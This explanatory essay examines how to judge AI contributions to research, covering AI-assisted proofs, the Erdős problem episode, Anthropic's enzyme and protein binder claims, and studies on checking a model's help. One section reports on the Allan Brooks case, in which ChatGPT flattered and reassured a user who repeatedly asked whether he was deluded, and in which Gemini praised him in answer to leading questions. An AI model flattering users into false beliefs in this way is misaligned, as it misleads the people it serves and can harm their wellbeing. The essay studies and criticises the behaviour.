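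Their most useful distinction is between where an argument came from and who verified it. If a model supplies a key step and the researchers check it, the step still came from the model, but readers have much better grounds for believing it. If a person writes most of a proof but relies on one unchecked step from a model, nobody has verified the whole proof.

They also distinguish checking a proof's calculations from checking its argument. In many modern proofs, mathematicians first argue that a theorem is true if certain calculations come out as expected, then use a computer to do the calculations. Even if the computer confirms every calculation, the theorem can still be false, because the argument connecting the calculations to it may contain a mistake.

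Tian and Narayanan applied the scheme to 24 recent results, using researchers' public statements. The table gives five of these results. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step of a proof written in its own formal language.

| Result | What AI supplied | What people supplied | Who checked the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the Gaussian completely monotone conjecture, about ten years old | The counterexample | The published analysis | Not clear from the disclosure |
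| Answer to a question about the entropy (uncertainty) of random bits | The proof, under interactive guidance | Guidance, a simpler argument and the paper | The author |
| A weak form of the Hellinger inequality | Much of the proof of one key inequality, and the Lean code | The reduction to that inequality, and the paper | Lean |
| A proof of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture | The proof and its detailed derivations | High-level direction and feedback | Lean |
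| Capacity of the binary deletion channel, to within a hundredth of a bit | Arguments, numerical checks and the manuscript | The question and the direction | Nobody, completely |

The proof of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture is among the clearest successes. The conjecture is that no yes-or-no fact about a string of random bits reveals more about a noisy copy of the string than the value of a single bit in the original does. Tian and Narayanan list four proofs that involved AI, including one by an internal OpenAI model, and Lean has checked three of them. The theorem is therefore very likely true, provided that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, which people still have to check.

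The last row, on the capacity of a deletion channel, is the opposite case. A deletion channel loses some of the bits sent through it, and its capacity is the highest rate at which information can get through reliably. AI agents did most of the work and audited one another, and computer checks certified the numerical parts. But the author said he didn't fully understand the proof, so Tian and Narayanan treat the result as provisional.

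Of the 24 results, Lean had checked the reasoning for seven, and authors or other experts had checked it for another seven. The deletion-channel result had no complete check. For the remaining nine, public information didn't show whether anyone had checked all the reasoning. People had chosen the main question in every case.

These counts don't show how often AI succeeds at information theory, because researchers mostly publish what worked. Some classifications are guesses based on incomplete disclosures, and one of the results is Tian's own. By design, the scheme doesn't rate a result's importance. Google DeepMind's 2026 scheme for AI-assisted mathematics grades both significance and autonomy. Grading the two separately is sensible, since a model can prove something trivial without help or supply one decisive step in the proof of a major theorem.

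### Solving a problem or finding its solution

A claim of discovery doesn't hold up if someone had already solved the problem. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, runs a public website that tracks which ones are open. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems. Bloom replied that the model had found published papers with the solutions.

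GPT-5 found those papers, but the mathematicians who wrote them had produced the proofs, so it was a mistake to say that GPT-5 had solved the problems. The search was still real help, because nobody maintaining the list had connected the papers with the problems, and a mathematician could have wasted months on a question that someone had already answered.

The same mistake can happen when a model writes its own proof. Checking the proof shows that it is correct, but not that it is new. An obscure paper may contain an earlier version under a different name, as with the copied research ideas that experts traced to their sources, and the model may have seen that paper in training. Mathematicians now keep a public record of AI contributions to Erdős problems, and have to revise an entry if someone finds an older solution.

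Announcements also leave out failed attempts. If a model solves two problems, it matters whether people tried it on five or five hundred, and how much they steered it. A more reliable test fixes the problems and budget in advance and counts every failure. Epoch AI's September 2026 runs on Erdős problems used fixed budgets for this reason. This design gives a better estimate of what a model can do alone, though someone still has to search the literature before calling a solution new.

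### An enzyme system in Copenhagen and California

In biology, a search of published papers may not be enough to check a claim of discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes, so a similar system could be valuable.

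Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* describes how people and Claude divided the work. About 950 agents running on Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. Anthropic said that people gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to follow.

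According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had already identified the system's enzyme, a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein as parts of a broader system, which it named ART. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a similar but distinct system.

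A few days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article published in the Irish Times, reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. In *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reports that Mestre said his group had studied the system for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. The group hadn't published its findings. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had been guided partly by their work.

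Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also said that Claude had not been trained on users' input and that its biology team had no access to that input.

These statements don't directly contradict each other. The Copenhagen group could have found the system first, and Claude could have found it later without their help. In that case, the group would deserve credit for being first, and Claude's search would still be impressive. But if the group's conversations reached the model, the search would be much weaker evidence of what Claude can discover, because the conversations might have pointed it to the right place.

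Outsiders can't easily tell which happened. To its credit, Anthropic gave a reply specific enough to be proved wrong, but only Anthropic has the training records. An independent auditor could search those records for the group's findings. Researchers could also repeat the 21-hour search with a model trained before the group first used Claude. If that model picked out the same system, leaked conversations couldn't explain the result. A failure might only mean that the older model was weaker.

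The biology also needs checking. Anthropic published the results as a preprint, before peer review, and said that the system's function was unknown. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and thought they merited further investigation. Anthropic released his comments, which concern whether the finding is interesting rather than who made it.

### Proteins that outside firms tested

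Anthropic has better evidence for another of its claims. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, it reports that two of its models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed binders, which are small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many modern drugs work by attaching to a target in this way. Across 15 targets, more than 20 percent of each model's designs worked, though the success rate ranged from zero to 90 percent depending on the target.

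Two firms outside Anthropic, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The tests measured whether each protein attached to its target, so a polished explanation from the model couldn't influence the outcome. This makes the basic claim, that the models can design working binders, fairly convincing, even though Anthropic reported the results.

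People supplied the targets and a long initial prompt, and Anthropic says these people had minimal involvement after that. The prompt could have contained much of an expert's strategy. To measure how much the prompt mattered, Anthropic could run the same models with a one-line request instead.

A lot was already known about most of the targets, which are common in tests of protein design. Anthropic chose them so it could compare its results with published ones, and says success rates of 10 to 15 percent are typical in the field. But published rates come from different teams working at different times. A fairer comparison would give human designers the same targets, software and number of attempts. It could also include designers working with Claude, a group Anthropic expects to do even better. Without those groups, the tests show what the models can produce, but not how much the models add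 to an expert's work.

### Leading a quarter of the research

According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. This category covers work that Claude leads under human supervision, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the research happens without people.

Anthropic discloses that its own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution because the choice of judge can change the result a great deal, as it did with CoTrace. If Anthropic used the same rater throughout, the rise is more reliable than the level, unless the rater is biased toward newer models' work.

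Anthropic could test the models' ratings by having people classify a random sample of the same work without seeing those ratings. Some of these people should come from outside the company, since staff may also misremember whose idea a project was. For each piece of work, the raters could record who chose the question, who decided what to try next and who noticed when something had gone wrong. They might agree on all of these facts and still disagree about who led.

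Like other shares of credit, even an accurate figure would not measure how much research Anthropic would lose without Claude, which also helps with work that people lead.

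## How can someone test a model's help in their own work?

Anthropic could hire outside raters to check how much of its research Claude leads. Someone who uses a model to write reports usually has no auditors and no comparison group, and her own impression of the model's help is unreliable. She can still keep records that test that impression. For work that matters, she could:

1. Write down her own answer or plan, and how sure she is of it, before she opens the model.
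2. Forecast how long the job will take with the model and how long it would take without it, then record the actual time.
3. Reduce the model's answer to bare claims and check each one.
4. Ask a fresh session, or a different model, to assess the work without saying whose it is.
5. Take the central claim to someone qualified to judge it.
6. Log each decision that changed because of the model.

Nobody has tested the six steps together, and the evidence for some of them is limited. Following all six would also take far too long for a routine email.

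### Answering first

An answer the analyst writes before using the model shows what she thought without its influence. Whether writing it also improves her work may depend on how much time she has. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asked them to write an essay defending a decision on a civic problem. The researchers randomly assigned each person to have a model for the first third of the time, for the last third, throughout, or never.

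With 30 minutes, people who began alone wrote better essays than people who had the model from the start, and they remembered the documents better. With only 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays. The groups rated their own critical thinking almost the same, so participants would probably not have noticed either effect. The people who began alone include those who never got the model, and nobody had to commit to an answer, so the benefit seems to come from working through the documents.

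*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 people committed to their own answer to each visual puzzle before seeing an AI's answer and then an explanation. They could change their answer after each. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 percent to 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. The explanation made people more confident but not more accurate, which the researchers could see only because they had recorded every stage.

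Every group gave a first answer, so the experiment can't show whether committing to one helps. Committing might even make people stubborn. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed, though that is sensible if their confidence was justified.

The first answer can also be "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which mostly wrong advice made people suspend judgement about 16 percentage points less often and lowered their accuracy by about 18 points. Higher stakes did not reliably change either effect. If the analyst writes down that she began with no idea, the note would remind her that her later confidence came from the model, but nobody has tested whether such a note makes people more careful.

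The forecast in step 2 can show that a job took longer with the model than she expected. To check her estimate of the time without the model, she has to do some similar jobs alone.

### Checking one claim at a time

The analyst can rewrite the model's answer as a list of bare claims, which removes the confident tone and the formatting. The false paragraph about a national trend becomes "Bus use fell across the country last year," which is much less impressive and which she can look up. A list of claims won't reveal a missing step, so she should also ask what else would have to be true for the conclusion to follow.

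It may help to turn each claim into a question and answer it from a source before looking at the model's version again. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test on 122 questions that a model had answered with low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points on questions the model had got right. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5 points, which could be due to chance. People who answered smaller parts of the questions, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this difference. But they were not checking a finished answer, so the result supports step 3 only indirectly.

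A person can also look for reasons the model might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which requiring people to do this reduced overreliance. It also notes that stricter requirements improved decisions but made the systems less pleasant to use. People may abandon a checking routine they find tiresome, so a short routine they keep up could be more useful than a thorough one.

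A general reminder to be careful probably does little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a randomised trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*. The same paper describes a study of 77 people who worked with a model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often didn't read the task properly and copied whole paragraphs, while the others read carefully and looked for specific passages. The careful readers may have been better at the tasks anyway, so adopting their habits might not give someone else the same results.

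### How often do people question an answer?

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied conversations that people had shared or allowed researchers to collect. Of 368,644 user replies to answers containing a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7 percent asked for support or disputed the answer. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most questioning, users questioned at least 70 percent of the answers. These conversations were more common in technical help than in writing tasks.

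People may also have checked some of the other 71.3 percent, because someone who looked up a claim elsewhere and then carried on would count as accepting it. Replying "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although the person is only asking the same model again. A language model labelled the replies, and one person checked a sample of its labels.

People say they check chatbots' answers fairly often. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. The most common method was to look for more information online, which wouldn't appear in a chat record.

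Answers often give users little to check. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9 percent of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33 percent, a ratio of about 24 to 1. Their detector was often wrong about the appeals, and correcting for this reduces the ratio to about 16 to 1. Some links may also have disappeared when the conversations were exported.

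### Do confidence labels and sources help?

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each looked at a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong. For example, the wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. Some screenshots included a confidence label, a percentage or icons for sources, and others had none.

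People could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale of accuracy, they rated correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect ones 3.63. Among people who saw an indication of confidence, high confidence raised the rating by 0.15 compared with low confidence, about as much as being correct did. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right.

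The differences between types of indicator were small, and they disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, as we would expect, since they no longer needed a label. The experiment shows that people respond to labels, but it can't show whether accurate labels would improve their judgement. It also can't show what people gain from reading a source, because participants saw only screenshots and couldn't open the links.

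People can also misunderstand a confidence percentage. In eight interviews, some people took a chatbot's confidence to be the chance that its answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

The evidence that sources help is stronger when people can use them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which sources helped people reject incorrect answers, while explanations made them rely on answers more. Warren and colleagues add that people in that research judged answers better when they checked the sources, though they still relied on some wrong ones. It therefore makes sense to open the source and look for the sentence that supports the claim.

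Explanations may help when the reader can follow them. In a later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people answered law-school logic questions with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5 percent, and those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5 percent. The group with explanations corrected 47.5 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2 percent for people who saw explanations of visual puzzles. A reader can test a written argument line by line more easily than a description of shapes. However, each group had only 20 people, and a newer model wrote the logic explanations, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference.

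### Breakthroughs from long conversations

Steps 4 and 5 matter most when someone believes they have made a discovery with a model. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reports that Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent 300 hours over 21 days in conversations that convinced him he had found a world-changing mathematical formula.

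Brooks had doubts throughout. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he repeatedly asked the chatbot whether he was deluded, and that it reassured him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later used OpenAI's own tools to analyse a conversation of more than 200 messages. He found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91 percent.

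He also looked for outside opinions. Four old friends were enthusiastic. When he asked Google's Gemini leading questions, it replied that such a theory would make him a modern Einstein. He later opened a new Gemini chat, described the case as a neutral hypothetical, and asked for the odds that the claim was wrong. Gemini put the chance of a real discovery at "approaching 0%". After half an hour of passing each chatbot's replies to the other, he accepted that the theory was false.

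*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a LessWrong post by eggsyntax, describes a more careful version of this check. The user chooses a leading model that hasn't seen her conversation with the first chatbot, turns off its memory and personalisation, and decides how much weight to give its verdict before reading it. She attaches a description of the project and its evidence, and asks for a critical analysis without saying that the project is hers. The suggested prompt mentions that models have fooled some people into believing they were doing original research, and asks how likely it is that this project is original research and how likely that the person behind it was fooled. If the verdict is critical, she shouldn't take it back to the first chatbot, which may persuade her to dismiss it.

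The post gives no error rates for this prompt, and they greatly affect how likely a project that passes is to be real. Suppose that one in 1,000 such projects is a real breakthrough, and that the fresh model approves 80 percent of the real ones and 5 percent of the others. Among 100,000 projects, it would approve 80 real breakthroughs and 4,995 false ones, so less than 2 percent of the approved projects would be real.

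A rejection could be wrong too. Gemini based its second verdict on a short description of Brooks's claim, and it might have rejected a true discovery described the same way. Before relying on a prompt, the analyst can try it on one piece of work she knows to be sound and one she knows to be flawed.

The post's next test is to state a specific numerical prediction, register it publicly, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. One commenter objected that good science doesn't always need a hypothesis or an experiment, since some of it is observation or simpler explanations for known results. The writer agreed with much of this but feared that people would use the exceptions as an excuse. The commenter also suggested asking whether the person knows the current state of the field they claim to have advanced.

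### Asking someone qualified

Brooks wrote to security agencies, cryptographers and astronomers, and almost nobody answered. One cryptography expert sent him some puzzles and then stopped replying. Silence is weak evidence against an idea, because experts ignore many messages without assessing them.

Milton describes another man who believed for months that he and a chatbot were building a new kind of AI companion. When he hired programmers to continue the project, they saw that his files contained only meaningless fragments of code. They could tell because they had the files and were being paid to use them.

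A small, concrete question is therefore more likely to get a useful answer than a claim of a revolutionary result. The bus report's central claim is that a school moved its starting time to an hour when no bus runs. The analyst can ask the school when lessons start and the bus company when the first bus arrives, and both can answer without reading her report or forming an opinion of AI.

### Logging changed decisions

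In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Some decided without advice. The others stated a preference, discussed it with ChatGPT or another person, and then made a final decision. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's advice nor the human's changed what they did with the money. Their opinions of the advice would therefore have been a poor measure of its effect.

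For each important decision, the analyst could note what she had planned, what she did, which suggestion changed her mind, and whether she had checked it. She should do this the same day, since people often misremember whose idea something was. Months later, she can add how the decision turned out.

She would have changed some decisions on a second look even without the model. She can allow for this by rereading her plan for five minutes before she opens the model, and logging only the changes she makes afterwards. The log will still miss some kinds of help, such as finding good evidence for what she had already decided.

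### What a personal coin toss can detect

To measure time saved, she could follow the design of METR's trial with programmers by listing her jobs, forecasting their times, and then tossing a coin for each one to decide whether to use the model. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect under the customary standard of proof, she needs roughly

jobs in each group = 15.7 × s² / d²

Here d is the logarithm of the ratio of typical times with and without the model, and s is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the times. If s is 0.8, one job commonly takes more than twice as long as another. If jobs take 20 percent longer with the model, d is log(1.2), or 0.182, and she needs 15.7 × 0.64 / 0.033, or about 300 jobs in each group, to detect the difference.

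Good forecasts reduce this number because they account for differences in job size. The table shows the approximate number of jobs in each group if forecasts reduce the unexplained variation from 0.8 to 0.5.

| True effect of the model | Without forecasts (s = 0.8) | With good forecasts (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs take half as long | 22 | 10 |
| Jobs take 20% less time | 200 | 80 |
| Jobs take 20% more time | 300 | 120 |
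| Jobs take 10% less time | 900 | 350 |

The forecasts would have to be very good. Forecasts with a correlation of r with the actual times (both on a logarithmic scale) reduce the variation from s to s × √(1 − r²), so reducing it from 0.8 to 0.5 takes a correlation of about 0.78. The programmers' forecasts in METR's trial had a correlation of about 0.6. At that level, she would need about 190 jobs in each group to detect a 20 percent slowdown.

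Even 120 jobs in each group means 240 in total, which would take her almost a year at five a week. By then, she would have more practice and probably be using a different model, so a personal trial can detect only large effects.

Suppose she completes 40 jobs with good forecasts and measures a saving of 20 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 42 percent less time to 10 percent more. A measured saving would need to be at least 27 percent to count as statistically reliable, so if the true saving is 20 percent, any statistically reliable saving she measured would be an overestimate.

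Many real effects may be too small for someone to detect in her own work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that workers who used AI for help with their tasks were 24.3 percent faster than those who used none, while workers who handed whole tasks to AI were 17.7 percent slower. The workers chose how to use AI, so AI may not have caused these differences. But a trial of 40 jobs would probably miss an effect of either size.

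### What to record instead

Some simpler records become useful much sooner. If the analyst compares her forecasts with the actual times on 20 jobs done with the model, she can estimate her average error to within about 25 percent (assuming a variation of 0.5). She won't learn how much time the model saves, but she will learn whether she regularly expects it to be faster than it is.

She can also count errors. If she checks 60 of the model's claims and finds none wrong, the true error rate is probably below 5 percent, which is 3 divided by the number of claims. This estimate assumes that the claims are independent and that she would notice an error. Sixty claims from one answer are weaker evidence than one claim from each of 60 answers, because a single misunderstanding can affect a whole answer.

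She should keep separate counts for different kinds of work, such as looking up dates, explaining trends and checking arithmetic. If the model's arithmetic is reliable but a third of its explanations fail, she knows to check the explanations more closely. If one kind of job seems to take half as long with the model, she can toss a coin to decide whether to use it on each of the next 20 jobs of that kind, as long as her forecasts for them are good.
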